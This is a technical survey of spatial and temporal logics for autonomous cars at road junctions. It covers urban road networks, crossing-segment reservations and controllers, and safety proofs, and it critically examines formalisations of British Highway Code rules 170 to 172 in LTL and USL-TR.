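Suppose car E arrives at a British crossroads from the west. It can turn left onto the northern road, drive straight on to the eastern one, or turn right onto the southern one. A lorry standing just beyond the eastern exit is therefore ahead of E if E drives straight on, but irrelevant if E turns. Cars from several directions drive over the same patch of tarmac in the middle, so it has no single direction of travel. On any busy roundabout, cars form a queue in which A is ahead of B, B is ahead of C, and C is ahead of A, which cannot happen on a straight road.

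MLSL selects the lanes of a view as an interval of lane numbers. Schwammberger (2017) pointed out in *Imperfect Knowledge in Autonomous Urban Traffic Manoeuvres* that such an interval can contain lanes that are not connected to each other at a junction.

### Lane segments and crossing segments

*An Abstract Model for Proving Safety of Autonomous Urban Traffic* (Hilscher and Schwammberger, 2016) replaced the numbered lanes with a graph, the urban road network, and extended MLSL to Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic (UMLSL). This version covered junctions of two roads with two lanes each. Schwammberger's 2018 paper of the same title generalised it to junctions of any size.

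An urban road network is a structure N = (V, E_d, E_u, ω), where

- V is the set of nodes, each of which is a lane segment or a crossing segment;
- E_d is the set of directed edges, which give the driving direction into, through and out of a junction and never join two lane segments;
- E_u is the set of undirected edges, which join neighbouring lane segments between which a car can change lanes;
- ω gives each node a length.

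To rule out pointless networks, every node must also have a predecessor and a successor, and there must be a road before and after every junction. A cul-de-sac therefore cannot simply stop. In *Distributed Controllers for Provably Life and Safe Car Manoeuvres on Freeways* (Schwammberger, 2019), it ends in a miniature junction of two crossing segments, where cars turn round and leave on the opposite lane.

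*Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* uses the example of a crossroads with left-hand traffic, eight lane segments numbered 0 to 7 and four crossing segments c0 to c3. Car E is on lane 6, and its planned right turn takes it along 6, c3, c2, c1 and 1. If lane 6 comes from the west and the edges inside the junction run clockwise, the possible turns are as follows.

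| Approach | Left turn | Straight on | Right turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| West, lane 6 | c3, then lane 5 | c3, c2, then lane 3 | c3, c2, c1, then lane 1 |
| North, lane 4 | c2, then lane 3 | c2, c1, then lane 1 | c2, c1, c0, then lane 7 |
| East, lane 2 | c1, then lane 1 | c1, c0, then lane 7 | c1, c0, c3, then lane 5 |
| South, lane 0 | c0, then lane 7 | c0, c3, then lane 5 | c0, c3, c2, then lane 3 |

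Each crossing segment lies on six of these twelve routes. On a lane segment, positions increase in the driving direction, and two cars can share the segment with a gap between them. *Simulative Performance Evaluation of a Provably Collision Free Approach* (Artmann, 2020) explains that a position on a crossing segment has a meaning only in relation to a particular manoeuvre. The model therefore treats each crossing segment as indivisible, so that it is either empty or wholly occupied by one car.

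### Paths, claims and reservations

Each car C has a path pth(C), an infinite sequence of nodes in which each node has an edge to the next. An index curr(C) marks the node where C's rear is, and pos(C) is the rear's position on that node. For example, car E's path is ⟨…, 6, c3, c2, c1, 1, …⟩. The controllers take the path as given and decide only when the car drives along it.

The traffic snapshot keeps the sets res(C) and clm(C) for lanes and adds the sets cres(C) for the crossing segments that C reserves and cclm(C) for those it claims. Four new transitions change these sets.

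| Transition | Effect |
|---|---|
| cc(C) | C claims all the crossing segments of its next manoeuvre |
| wd cc(C) | C gives up this claim |
| rc(C) | C's claimed crossing segments become reserved |
| wd rc(C) | C gives up all its reserved crossing segments |

A car may claim crossing segments only while it reserves exactly one lane and claims no other, so it cannot enter a junction in the middle of a lane change. However, a car can now reserve two lanes without changing lanes. In the published example, car B reserves parts of lanes 6 and 5 and the crossing segment c3 between them because it is turning left in front of E.

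On a motorway, a claim is as long as the safety envelope. At a junction, it covers every crossing segment the car will need, however far the envelope reaches. Claiming all the segments at once prevents a deadlock that could occur if cars claimed and reserved them one at a time. Four cars driving straight on could then block each other for good without colliding. The car from the west would hold c3 and wait for c2, the one from the north would hold c2 and wait for c1, the one from the east would hold c1 and wait for c0, and the one from the south would hold c0 and wait for c3.

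### Unbending the view

The chop operator cuts a straight stretch of road into a part behind and a part ahead. To make it work at a junction, Hilscher and Schwammberger laid the nodes of a route end to end, as if someone had pulled the bend straight. The result is a virtual lane. A virtual view is again a triple V = (L, X, E), but L is now a list of parallel virtual lanes instead of an interval of lane numbers. For E's right turn, it is

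L = ⟨⟨6, c3, c2, c1, 1⟩, ⟨7, c0, 0⟩⟩

The first virtual lane is E's own route. The second contains the opposite lanes of the same two roads and the crossing segment that connects them. The view follows E's direction, so traffic on the second virtual lane runs against the order of the list, from lane 0 through c0 to lane 7.

A larger junction can require more virtual lanes. In one of Schwammberger's examples, the junction has eight crossing segments, and E turns into a road with two lanes in each direction. One route passes through four crossing segments to the nearer exit lane, and another passes through five to the farther one. Each route produces its own pair of virtual lanes, and Schwammberger combines these pairs into one view.

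The virtual view is useful only if E can also find the other cars in it. A car's envelope may now extend over several nodes, so the model computes a set of segments with an interval on each. Suppose lane 6 is 100 metres long, each crossing segment 10 metres and lane 1 80 metres. B's rear is at 95 on lane 6 and its envelope ends 3 metres into lane 5, so B occupies lane 6 from 95 to 100, all of c3, and lane 5 from 0 to 3. On E's virtual lane, which runs continuously from 0 to 210 metres, B occupies 95 to 110. The last three metres of B's envelope are missing from E's view because lane 5 is not on E's route.

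UMLSL has the same operators as MLSL for country roads, including length measurement. It adds one basic formula, cs, which is true of a stretch that consists of crossing segments. The formula re(c) is true of part of a virtual lane if c has reserved every node in that part and c's intervals on those nodes cover the part completely. In the example, re(B) is true of the stretch from 95 to 110, and re(B) ∧ cs is true of the stretch from 100 to 110.

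An oncoming car straightens the road from its own side, so its view is E's view rotated by 180 degrees. Schwammberger noted that a formula true for E, such as re(E) ⌢ free ⌢ cs, has to be reversed to cs ⌢ free ⌢ re(E) for the oncoming car. Checks for overlapping space, such as ⟨re(c) ∧ re(d)⟩, are the same in both directions.

### Is there a crossing ahead?

E should start negotiating for space when it gets close to the junction and no other car is in between. The formula for this is

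ca(E) ≡ ⟨re(E) ⌢ (free ∧ ℓ < d_c ∧ ¬cs) ⌢ cs⟩

It requires three adjoining stretches of one virtual lane: E's reservation, a free piece of ordinary lane shorter than a fixed distance d_c, and a piece of crossing. Suppose d_c is 50 metres, and E is 5 metres long and drives at 12 metres per second (about 43 km/h). If E brakes at 8 metres per second squared, its braking distance is 9 metres and its envelope is 14 metres.

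| E's reservation on lane 6 | What lies in front of it | ca(E) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 34 | 66 metres of free lane, then c3 | false, because the gap is too long |
| 70 to 84 | 16 metres of free lane, then c3 | true |
| 70 to 84 | 11 metres of free lane, then car B | false, because B is in the way |
| 86 to 100 | c3 at once | false, because no free lane is left |

In the second row, the cuts are at 84 and 100. ca(E) doesn't require the crossing segment to be free. If it did, ca(E) would become false as soon as E claimed c3, but E's controller needs the formula to stay true while E holds the claim.

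The fourth row shows why cars must stop a little before the junction. A stretch counts as free only if it is longer than zero, so E's controller would not detect a junction that E's envelope already touches. Schwammberger therefore requires the distance controller to keep a positive distance from any junction the car is not permitted to enter.

The distance d_c also affects overtaking. Once a junction is within d_c, a car must withdraw any claim to a neighbouring lane and may not start another lane change, but it may finish overtaking if it has already begun. So d_c must be long enough to complete an overtake, and junctions must be at least d_c apart. By the estimate for country roads, passing a car at 80 km/h takes about 500 metres. Few towns have junctions that far apart, so the model fits streets where overtaking takes little distance or does not happen.

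### The crossing controller

Between junctions, a car uses the lane-change controller for country roads, and its distance controller runs all the time. The crossing controller is a third timed automaton. Artmann described the 2018 version, which has five states and assumes that every car perceives the full envelopes of all others. (With less knowledge, cars have to ask each other for permission, as they do on the motorway.)

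- In q₀, E's reservation overlaps no other. When ca(E) becomes true, the controller moves to q₁.
- In q₁, E claims all the crossing segments of its route, which leads to q₂.
- In q₂, the controller evaluates the potential-collision check pc(c) from the motorway. If it is true of any car, E withdraws the claim and returns to q₁. Otherwise the controller sets its clock to zero and moves to q₃.
- In q₃, E may hold its claim for at most a time t_c while the check keeps finding nothing. If a conflict appears or the time runs out, E withdraws and returns to q₁. If E is not changing lanes, it can turn the claim into a reservation and go to q₄.
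- In q₄, E drives through the junction, which takes at most a time t_cr. It then gives up its crossing segments and returns to q₀.

Suppose that E claims c3, c2 and c1 while a car from the south is turning left. That car needs only c0, so E can reserve its segments and both cars can cross at the same time. If the other car is instead driving straight on from the east, it has reserved c1 and c0, so E finds the overlap on c1, withdraws its claim and tries again. A reserved segment counts as free once the car has physically passed it, so E's check succeeds as soon as the car from the east is entirely on c0, even though that car is still in the junction.

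As on the motorway, two cars may repeatedly claim the same space and withdraw. Schwammberger (2020) used a model checker in her doctoral thesis, *Distributed controllers for provably safe, live and fair autonomous car manoeuvres*, to examine whether every car gets its turn.

### Why two cars never hold the same crossing segment

Safety is again the formula Safe, under which no two cars' reservations overlap. The proof is the same induction on transitions, except that every car must now also have a crossing controller. Most steps carry over from the motorway proof. Claiming crossing segments, withdrawing a claim and giving up reserved segments still cannot create an overlap. The country-road controller handles lane changes between junctions. The passing of time and changes of acceleration are safe by assumption, but the distance controller must now stop E before a junction in which E has reserved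 nothing, as well as keep E away from the car in front.

The new step is rc(E). Suppose E is about to reserve c3, c2 and c1. Its controller is in q₃, so no other car has reserved or claimed any of these segments. The transition rc(E) changes only E's own sets, so the other cars keep the segments they had and no overlap can arise. If instead a car M from the east has claimed c1 and c0 while E is claiming c3, c2 and c1, both claims contain c1. Then pc(M) is true for E and pc(E) is true for M, so neither can reserve c1 until the other withdraws. If E had already reserved c1, M would find the reservation when it checked.

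The last sentence depends on how M perceives a reservation, and Artmann found a gap in the formal definitions. A car perceives another car's reservation only where that car's envelope currently is. When E turns its claim into a reservation in the example above, its envelope still ends at 84, 16 metres short of the junction. M could see E's claim to c1, but rc(E) removes the claim before the envelope arrives. M therefore finds c1 free and can reserve it too, and both cars approach c1 without knowing of the conflict. Since re(E) is not yet true of c1, the formula Safe doesn't detect the conflict either and stays true until both envelopes have reached the segment.

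Schwammberger confirmed to Artmann that this behaviour was not intended. Artmann suggests extending the perceived envelope of a car that has reserved crossing segments at least to the end of its manoeuvre. The controller itself needs a repair of this kind, because q₄ requires E to have a reservation on a crossing segment as soon as it enters that state. Under the literal definitions, E could not move from q₃ to q₄ while its envelope is still on lane 6.

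With the repair, the induction step works, and by the theorem two cars never hold the same crossing segment while both still need it. A segment that E has already passed may remain in the set cres(E) for a few seconds, and another car can safely reserve it during that time.

One assumption with no exact counterpart on the motorway concerns the time limit t_cr, after which the controller gives up E's crossing segments. Giving them up is safe only if E has left them. The potential-collision check covers the space E has claimed inside the junction, but not the space beyond it on lane 1. If a traffic jam on lane 1 forces E to stop on c1, E may still be there when t_cr runs out. The proof excludes this case by assuming that t_cr is the longest time any car needs to cross any junction.

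The other assumption is geometric. On a motorway lane, reservations that do not overlap cover different ground, but at a junction, two cars with different crossing segments are on different ground only if the graph divides the junction into segments correctly.

### How finely to cut the junction

A designer could model a whole junction as a single crossing segment, but every turn would then conflict with every other, and cars would cross one at a time. With four segments, a few pairs of turns become compatible. E's right turn uses c3, c2 and c1. Of the nine turns that cars from the other three roads can make, only the left turn from the south avoids all three.

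Some of these conflicts exist only in the model. Artmann gave the example of two turns that share a crossing segment although the cars' trajectories never touch. In left-hand traffic, this example corresponds to E's right turn and a left turn from the north. Both cars need c2, so one has to wait, even though E drives through the middle of the junction and the other car stays close to the kerb in the corner. Cutting c2 into smaller pieces could separate the two routes, but it would make the graph larger and the paths longer.

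The opposite error, where the graph gives different segments to two trajectories that overlap on the ground, is dangerous because both cars pass their checks and may collide while Safe remains true. A good graph should therefore give two routes a common segment exactly when cars on them could hit each other.

Artmann avoided this problem when he implemented the controller in a traffic simulator. The controller uses crossing segments only to determine whether two manoeuvres conflict, and the answer is fixed for a given junction. He took the simulator's twelve trajectories through a four-way junction, widened each into a strip 2.5 metres across, and had a program compare every pair once and record the results in a 12-by-12 table. Cars claim whole strips instead of segments. The program also computes where each conflict ends, so that waiting cars can start before a manoeuvre is over. For example,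 a car on one 14.2-metre left turn no longer blocks the right turn from the same approach once its front bumper has reached 8.2 metres.

Long vehicles are harder to accommodate. The British Highway Code warns drivers that a long vehicle may need the whole junction to turn. According to *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules*, the potential-collision check already covers this because such a vehicle would claim all the crossing segments, but this only works if the road network includes a suitable path. In the example network, an articulated lorry turning left from lane 6 has the path 6, c3, 5 and claims only c3, even if it swings out over c2. The only path from lane 6 to lane 5 that includes c2 is 6, c3, c2, c1, c0, c3, 5, a full circle round the junction. This would reserve enough space, but in the model the lorry would have to drive 50 metres through the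 junction for a turn of perhaps 15. A designer could add an edge from c2 to lane 5, which gives the path 6, c3, c2, 5, but the graph would then also let a small car take that path and reserve space it doesn't need.

The graph also determines which manoeuvres are possible. The four crossing segments form a ring, so E can make a U-turn along the path 6, c3, c2, c1, c0, 7. As Artmann observed, forbidding U-turns would require a considerably different graph. A roundabout that connects the same four roads can have the same graph as the crossroads. The safety proof therefore covers both, but a rule that applies only on roundabouts would need an extra mark in the model to show where it applies.

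### Crossing lanes instead of a graph

Xu and Li (2016), in *A Spatial Logic for Modeling and Verification of Collision-Free Control of Vehicles*, extended MLSL to junctions without using a graph. They kept its horizontal lanes and added vertical lanes that intersect them. Schwammberger described the result as a grid of spaces, each of which may belong to a horizontal lane, a vertical lane or no lane, for instance where a building stands.

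In such a grid, E turns right by following a horizontal lane until it meets a vertical one, then driving down the vertical lane. The model stays close to a street map, and east and south mean the same for every car, whereas each UMLSL view depends on the route of its ego car. The weakness is that real roads don't always meet at right angles. A graph can represent a roundabout or a slanting side street because it records only what connects to what, but a grid can only approximate them in horizontal and vertical steps.

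Xu and Li's results are also narrower. They checked safety properties such as collision avoidance on T-junctions and, according to Schwammberger, built a controller only for that case. Their model advances time in discrete steps, while the urban traffic snapshot can evolve over any length of time. With one-second steps, a car could enter a space 0.2 seconds before another car has left it, and a checker that used only the state at each step might miss the overlap.

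Xu and Li's logic can express closed roads directly, but they are awkward to represent in the urban road network. Suppose workers dig up the second half of lane 6. The lane segment is a single node, so deleting it would close the first half too. Splitting it into two lane segments does not help, because no directed edge may join one lane segment to another. The designer would have to insert a crossing segment where there is no junction, or place an imaginary parked car on the roadworks to reserve the space.

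## Three British junction rules in spatial and temporal logic

The crossing controller keeps cars apart, but its model contains no stop signs, pedestrians or cyclists. Rules 170 to 172 of the British Highway Code need all three. They open the code's section on road junctions, which has fourteen rules. Researchers have formalised them once in LTL, as an order of events, and once in an extension of UMLSL, as an arrangement of space. In shortened form, the versions they worked from are:

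- Rule 170: watch out for road users. Give way to pedestrians who have started to cross a road you are turning into. Look all around before emerging, and enter or join a road only when there is a safe gap.
- Rule 171: at a stop sign with a solid white line, stop behind the line, then wait for a safe gap.
- Rule 172: where broken white lines cross your road at a junction, give way to main-road traffic.

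Rule 170 uses "should", while Rules 171 and 172 use "MUST", which the code reserves for legal duties. Neither formalisation keeps this difference.

### The rules as an order of events

Alves, Dennis and Fisher (2021), in *A Double-Level Model Checking Approach for an Agent-Based Autonomous Vehicle*, translated the three rules into four LTL formulas. With shorter names for the propositions, they are:

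| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| 170, entering | G((watch ∧ ¬cross ∧ gap) → ((gap ∧ ¬cross) U enter)) |
| 170, giving way | G((watch ∧ cross) → give_way) |
| 171 | stop_sign → G(stop U (gap ∧ (gap U enter))) |
| 172 | G((on_road ∧ enter) ∧ ((broken_line ∨ give_way_sign) → give_way)) |

Here *watch* means that the car is watching for road users, *cross* means that a road user is crossing the junction, and *gap* means that there is a safe gap, which another program has to detect.

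Both formulas for rule 170 begin with *watch*. If a car never watches, the conditions are never fulfilled and both formulas are true, even if it drives straight into a group of pedestrians. The first formula has a second weakness. Once a watching car has a gap, the gap must last until the car enters, and the car must enter at some point. A cautious driver who judges a gap too short and lets it close would make the formula false. A shorter formula avoids both problems:

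G(enter → (watch ∧ ¬cross ∧ gap))

An earlier version, in Alves, Dennis and Fisher's *Formalisation and Implementation of Road Junction Rules on an Autonomous Vehicle*, had the form G(watch U (¬cross ∧ gap)) → F enter. G ("always") covers only the condition, so the consequence applies only to a car that meets the condition at every instant. The formula also requires that car to enter eventually, whereas the rule only permits it to enter.

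The formula for rule 171 is easiest to test on two cars at a stop sign, where car A obeys the rule and car B drives through without stopping.

| Instant | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | approaches | stops | waits | enters | drives on |
| Gap for A | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Car B | approaches | approaches | enters | inside | drives on |
| Gap for B | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

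The G means that the part in brackets must be true at every instant. For car A, it is false at instant 0, when A is still moving and has no gap. It is true from instants 1 to 3 and false again at 4, because A would have to enter the junction a second time. A car could therefore satisfy the formula only by returning to the same junction forever.

Deleting the G makes matters worse. The formula would then apply only at instant 0, where it is false of A and true of B. A formula φ U ψ does not require φ at all if ψ is true immediately, and B has a gap from the start. The duty to stop therefore disappears whenever the road is clear, which is exactly when a driver is most tempted to ignore the sign. Two formulas together do what the rule requires:

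G((stop_sign ∧ arrive) → (¬enter U stop))

G((stop_sign ∧ enter) → gap)

The new proposition *arrive* is true only at the instant when the car comes within a chosen distance of the junction, here instant 0. A satisfies both formulas. B does not satisfy the first, because it enters at instant 2 without having stopped.

In the formula for rule 172, *enter* stands under "always" as a conjunct, although it should be a condition. As printed, the formula requires the car to be entering the junction at every instant of its existence, so it is false of every real car. Alves and colleagues explain it in words as a conditional, which suggests a slip with the brackets. Moving *enter* to the left of the arrow gives

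G((on_road ∧ enter ∧ (broken_line ∨ give_way_sign)) → give_way)

This is better but still odd, because a car giving way to a van is waiting, not entering. A simpler version would copy the red-light rule: G(((broken_line ∨ give_way_sign) ∧ main_traffic) → ¬enter), where *main_traffic* is true when vehicles on the main road are close enough to matter.

### An agent at a junction of nine cells

Alves and colleagues used the formulas to guide the design of a program that makes an autonomous car's decisions at a junction. The program is a belief-desire-intention agent, which stores beliefs about the world and goals, and chooses among prepared plans. Each plan has a trigger, a guard and a list of actions. For example, one plan's trigger is a new belief that there is a safe gap, its guard is the belief that no road user is there, and its action is to enter.

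They checked the design and the finished program separately. The design consists of five timed automata in the model checker UPPAAL, one each for the car, the junction, the traffic sign, a road user and the safe gap. The junction automaton counts the road users who are crossing and signals to the car that the junction is free only when the count is zero. The car then checks for a safe gap and either enters or waits and tries again. UPPAAL confirmed 18 properties of this design with up to three road users, each in a hundredth of a second or less. The most important is that the car never enters while a road user is crossing.

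Some of the 18 properties concern time. For instance, the car's clock must show at least 2 units when the car enters, and between 1 and 5 while it waits. Alves and colleagues supplied these numbers because the Highway Code has none. They regard the numbers as an example of what a digital code would have to add, because human readers assume that waiting lasts a reasonable time.

For the second check, they wrote the agent in the programming language Gwendolen and examined it with AJPF, a model checker for agents. The junction is now a grid of nine cells. A generator sets at random which sign the agent finds, whether a road user is in the way and whether there is a gap. AJPF explored about 700 states and confirmed 12 properties in six to ten seconds each.

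None of the 30 properties is one of the LTL formulas in the table. This is fortunate for rule 170, because the last AJPF property is very close to the repaired version: if the agent enters, it believes that there is a safe gap and no road user. However, the property concerns the agent's beliefs, so an agent whose camera misses a cyclist would still satisfy it.

The check establishes less about Rules 171 and 172. When the agent perceives a stop sign, its plan adds the belief *stopped* without any action that stops the car. The plan for a give-way sign adds *given_way* and *stopped* in the same way, and the agent then behaves exactly as it does at a stop sign. The two AJPF properties that mention these beliefs have the form (sign ∧ stopped) → G(goal), with no "always" in front. On the usual reading of LTL, such a formula applies to the first instant, when the agent has not yet acquired the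 belief *stopped*, so it is true whatever the agent does later.

Alves and colleagues acknowledge that their model has a single car without speed or trajectory, that it does not deal with collision avoidance, and that model checking becomes impractical if the grid grows much larger. They also identify the spatial elements the model lacks and suggest multi-lane spatial logic as a way to represent a safe gap.

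### What USL-TR adds to the urban model

In *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules*, Schwammberger and Alves took up this suggestion. Their logic, USL-TR, keeps the urban road network and all the operators of UMLSL. The traffic snapshot gains two components:

- obj assigns to each static object a set of places, each consisting of a segment and a position on it;
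- aut assigns to each road user the value true if it is autonomous and false if it is not.

A static object is a point. In one published example, obj(Stop) = {(0, 98), (4, 198)}, so there is one stop sign at position 98 on lane 0 and another at position 198 on lane 4. The lanes that lead away from the junction have no entry, which makes clear whom a sign applies to. Two new transitions, place and rm, add and remove objects, such as a warning sign that workers take down after repairing the road. A third, switch(C), reverses the flag of car C when a human driver takes over or hands back control.

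Pedestrians are also static objects, because the road network has no pavements for them to walk on. Schwammberger and Alves compare this to a virtual crosswalk that appears when somebody wants to cross and disappears afterwards. A pedestrian crossing lanes 2 and 3 is a pair of points, {(2, 90), (3, 90)}.

The logic has two new atoms, and one old atom changes its meaning:

- ob(o) is true of a view that consists of a single point on a single segment, if the object o is at that point;
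- ru(c) is true if c's reservation fills the whole view and c is not autonomous;
- re(c) is true if c's reservation fills the whole view and c is autonomous.

### Safe gap, stop sign, pedestrian

The basic formula for a safe gap is a free stretch at least as long as the ego car:

sg(E) ≡ free ∧ ℓ ≥ size_E

Since a gap on some other junction is of no use to E, a second formula ties it to the junction in front:

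sg_I(E) ≡ ⟨(re(E) ∧ ¬cs) ⌢ (free ∧ ¬cs) ⌢ (sg(E) ∧ cs)⟩

It is true if E's reservation lies on an ordinary lane, followed by some free lane and then by a large enough free stretch of crossing. The checks for a stop sign and for a pedestrian have the same structure:

sta(E) ≡ ⟨re(E) ⌢ (free ∧ ℓ < d_st) ⌢ ob(Stop)⟩

pa(E) ≡ ⟨re(E) ⌢ (free ∧ ℓ < d_p) ⌢ ob(Ped)⟩

Here d_st and d_p are the distances within which the sign or the pedestrian matters. Suppose lane 0 is 100 metres long with a stop sign at 98 metres, and d_st is 30 metres. Car E is again 5 metres long and drives at 12 metres per second, so its reservation is 14 metres long.

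| E's reservation on lane 0 | Between the reservation and the sign | sta(E) |
|---|---|---|
| 46 to 60 | 38 free metres | false, because the sign is too far away |
| 61 to 75 | 23 free metres | true |
| 61 to 75 | another car, which reserves 80 to 92 | false, because that car is in the way |
| 85 to 99 | nothing, because the reservation covers the sign | false |

In the second row, the cuts are at 75 and 98, and ob(Stop) is true of the last part, which is the single point 98.

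In the last row, E's front bumper is at 90 and it needs 9 metres to stop, so it can no longer halt before the sign. The formula becomes false at this moment, and a controller that relies on it would have no reason to brake. The same problem arises if a pedestrian steps into the road inside E's braking distance, because pa(E) is then false from the start. Adding a second case, ⟨re(E) ⌢ ob(Stop)⟩, to the stop-sign check with "or" would help, as would a similar case for pedestrians. In the last row, the new stop-sign case is true with a cut at 98, because re(E) holds for any part of the reservation.

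Schwammberger and Alves use the pedestrian check in a two-state timed automaton that serves as a controller for rule 170. In q₀ the car drives normally. When pa(E) becomes true, the controller sets the acceleration to −a and moves to q₁. When pa(E) becomes false, it accelerates at a and returns to q₀. They assume that a is large enough for the car to stop before it reaches the pedestrian. If the brakes are too weak, the reservation eventually touches the pedestrian's position, pa(E) becomes false and the controller accelerates. With the second case added, it would keep braking.

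The pedestrian check fits the current Highway Code better than its LTL counterpart does. The Department for Transport's *Alteration to The Highway Code* lists rule 170 among the amended rules, and the Highway Code's *Using the road (159 to 203)* now instructs drivers to give way to pedestrians "crossing or waiting to cross". The proposition *cross* covers only pedestrians who are already crossing. The virtual crosswalk appears for anyone about to cross, so pa(E) already includes both groups.

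### Stopping behind the line

When sta(E) is true, the car should brake to a standstill, but USL-TR has no atom for speed. Rule 171 also requires the car to stop behind the line. None of the 2021 formulas includes a line, so a car that stops with its bonnet in the junction, or 20 metres too early, would still satisfy them.

Both gaps can be closed with the means of the logic. Only a stationary car reserves no more than its own length. If len_E is the physical length of E, then

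standing(E) ≡ ¬⟨re(E) ∧ ℓ > len_E⟩

is true of an autonomous car on an ordinary lane exactly when its speed is zero. With the line as another static object, E has stopped correctly if

standing(E) ∧ ⟨re(E) ⌢ (free ∧ ℓ < 2) ⌢ ob(Line)⟩

For a line at 98, the formula is true if E is stopped and occupies the stretch from 92 to 97. If E occupies 94 to 99, its reservation covers the line and the formula is false. The 2-metre limit is arbitrary, and somebody would have to decide how far back from the line a driver may stop.

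### Cyclists and other human road users

Schwammberger and Alves rely on the crossing controller's potential-collision check pc(c) for the first part of rule 170, "watch out for road users". The check compares E's claim with re(c) and cl(c). Under their own definition of re, it does not apply to non-autonomous road users, although they say it now does because the set of identifiers includes them. In the crossroads with four crossing segments of 10 metres each, E waits on lane 0 to drive straight on and has claimed c0 and c3. A cyclist M, who came from the west and is turning left, occupies c3. Since M is not autonomous, re(M) is false everywhere, and M has no claim either. pc(M) is therefore false, and E may turn its claim into a reservation.

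The formula Safe doesn't reveal the error, because it also uses re, and re(M) stays false while E drives into M. Testing for a gap beforehand would not have helped, because c0 alone is 10 metres long and the stationary E needs only 5.

The repair is to add ru(c) to the check:

pc(c) ≡ c ≠ ego ∧ ⟨cl(ego) ∧ (re(c) ∨ ru(c) ∨ cl(c))⟩

Safe needs the same change, and so do the formulas about E itself if they are to apply to human drivers, as Schwammberger and Alves intend. sta(E) becomes false as soon as a person takes over the driving, because switch(E) makes re(E) false. An abbreviation such as occ(c) ≡ re(c) ∨ ru(c) could replace re wherever it now stands for occupied space, which would fix all of these formulas.

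### Looking all around

The third part of rule 170 becomes

look(E) ≡ ⟨(re(E) ∧ cs) ⌢ (¬cs ∧ sg(E))⟩ ∧ (¬∃c: pc(c)) ∧ ¬pa(E)

E must be on the junction with a safe gap on the road behind it, no potential collision and no pedestrian ahead. The printed formula omits the brackets around the second condition. If a quantifier covers everything to its right, as in the earlier motorway formulas, the printed version would be true whenever a pedestrian is ahead.

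The second condition also tests nothing when a car is already crossing. The car has turned its claim into a reservation, so pc(c) is false for every c, regardless of the traffic around it.

A different reading of the rule would solve this. Schwammberger and Alves take "emerging" to mean leaving the junction, whereas the Highway Code uses it to mean coming out of a side road. In rule 172, the emerging driver is still behind the broken white lines and has not yet entered the junction. The check for "look all around" should therefore come on the approach, while E can still give up its claim.

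### Traffic that has not arrived yet

Drivers at a stop sign mostly want to know whether a car is coming and how fast, but the formula sg_I(E) measures the gap by the size of E and counts other vehicles only in the space they have reserved or claimed.

Suppose car E is waiting on lane 0 with its front bumper at position 97, ready to drive straight on. Car H, driven by a human, is approaching from the east at 15 metres per second, with its front bumper 25 metres from the junction. H needs 14 metres to brake, so its reservation ends 11 metres short of the junction. The crossing segment c0 is therefore free, and sg_I(E) is true. H will reach c0 in 2.3 seconds, but if E accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, its rear will not leave c0 for 4.2 seconds. H would have to brake hard to avoid hitting E, so the gap is unsafe by ordinary driving standards even though sg_I(E) is true.

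If H were autonomous, its crossing controller would probably have claimed c1 and c0 by now, so c0 would not count as free. The model handles approaching traffic well as long as everybody announces their plans. A human driver has no crossing controller, and USL-TR has no rule for human drivers to make claims.

A repaired formula has to include the approach lanes. When E drives straight on, its view contains only its own road and the road opposite, so H's lane is missing. Schwammberger had already defined a larger multi-view in 2017, for cars that cannot perceive the braking distances of others. This multi-view combines E's road with each of the other roads at the junction in turn. With it, E could require every approach lane to be free for the distance that traffic covers while E crosses, which is 63 metres for traffic at 15 metres per second and a crossing time of 4.2 seconds.

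### Giving way by priority

For rule 172, Schwammberger and Alves define a check for a give-way sign, gwa(E), in the same way as sta(E). To make E give way, they use a feature that Bischopink and Schwammberger had added to the crossing controller for fairness. Each car receives a priority on arrival that rises as it waits. A car at a give-way sign gets a penalty and a car on the main road gets a bonus, so that main-road traffic always goes first.

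Whether it always does depends on the point values, which the proposal does not specify. If the penalty and bonus are 10 points each and waiting earns one point per second, a side-road car outscores a newly arrived main-road car after 20 seconds. It would then go first and break rule 172. If no amount of waiting can make up for the penalty, the rule holds, but the side-road car may wait for ever if the main road is busy. Fairness therefore conflicts with right of way, which the Highway Code puts first.

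### From sentences to automata

USL-TR describes single moments, so the order of events must be expressed separately. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* proposes a fixed series of steps for this. An engineer first draws a rule as an activity diagram, a kind of flowchart with actions and decisions but no formal meaning. The engineer then adds clocks to measure durations and USL-TR formulas as conditions, which turns the diagram into a timed automaton.

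The diagram for rule 170 has three stages: away from the junction, at the junction and on the junction. These stages correspond to locations L0, L1 and L3 in the automaton, and L2 represents the decision about the gap.

- From L0 to L1: the car comes within a distance d_c of the junction.
- From L1 to L2: there is no potential collision and no pedestrian ahead.
- From L2 to L3: the same two conditions still hold, sg_I(E) is true, and the check has taken between t₁ and t₂ time units.
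- From L2 back to L1: one of the conditions has failed, and the car starts again.

The transition to L3 combines two formulas that do not work together. To find a potential collision, E needs a claim on the crossing segments. But claimed space is not free, even if the claim is E's own, so sg_I(E) is false while E holds that claim. Whenever the transition is possible, E therefore has no claim, and the collision check has nothing to compare. Testing for the gap first, then making the claim and checking for collisions, would avoid the conflict but require one more location.

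The automaton for rule 171 introduces the solid white line (SWL) as a separate object, and its condition for noticing the sign is ob(Stop) ∧ ob(SWL). As printed, this condition is false in every ordinary view, because ob is true only of a single point. It needs the same frame as sta(E), and a separate frame for each object if the line is a metre or two from the sign. The automaton also leaves the action of stopping abstract. It requires the car to spend some time on its check, but a car that creeps forward during this time would satisfy it.

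The proposal is a research preview, and its verification steps are planned but not yet done. One is to search for conflicting rules, such as those for a red light and for a green arrow that permits a turn. Another is to translate the automata back into agents like the one Alves and colleagues checked. The size of a safe gap is still an open question because it depends on the road surface, the weather and the brakes.

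### The other eleven rules

Schwammberger and Alves expected the rest of the junction section to cause few difficulties, since it involves similar elements. No one appears to have since formalised rules 173 to 183 in USL-TR, but some of them seem easy to formalise as worded in the Highway Code. Under rule 173, a driver crossing a dual carriageway may wait in the middle if the central reservation is deep enough for the whole vehicle, which can be expressed as a comparison of lengths. Rule 175 lets a driver continue on amber if the car is so close to the line that stopping might cause a collision. The nearest equivalent in the model is that E's reservation already extends over the line.

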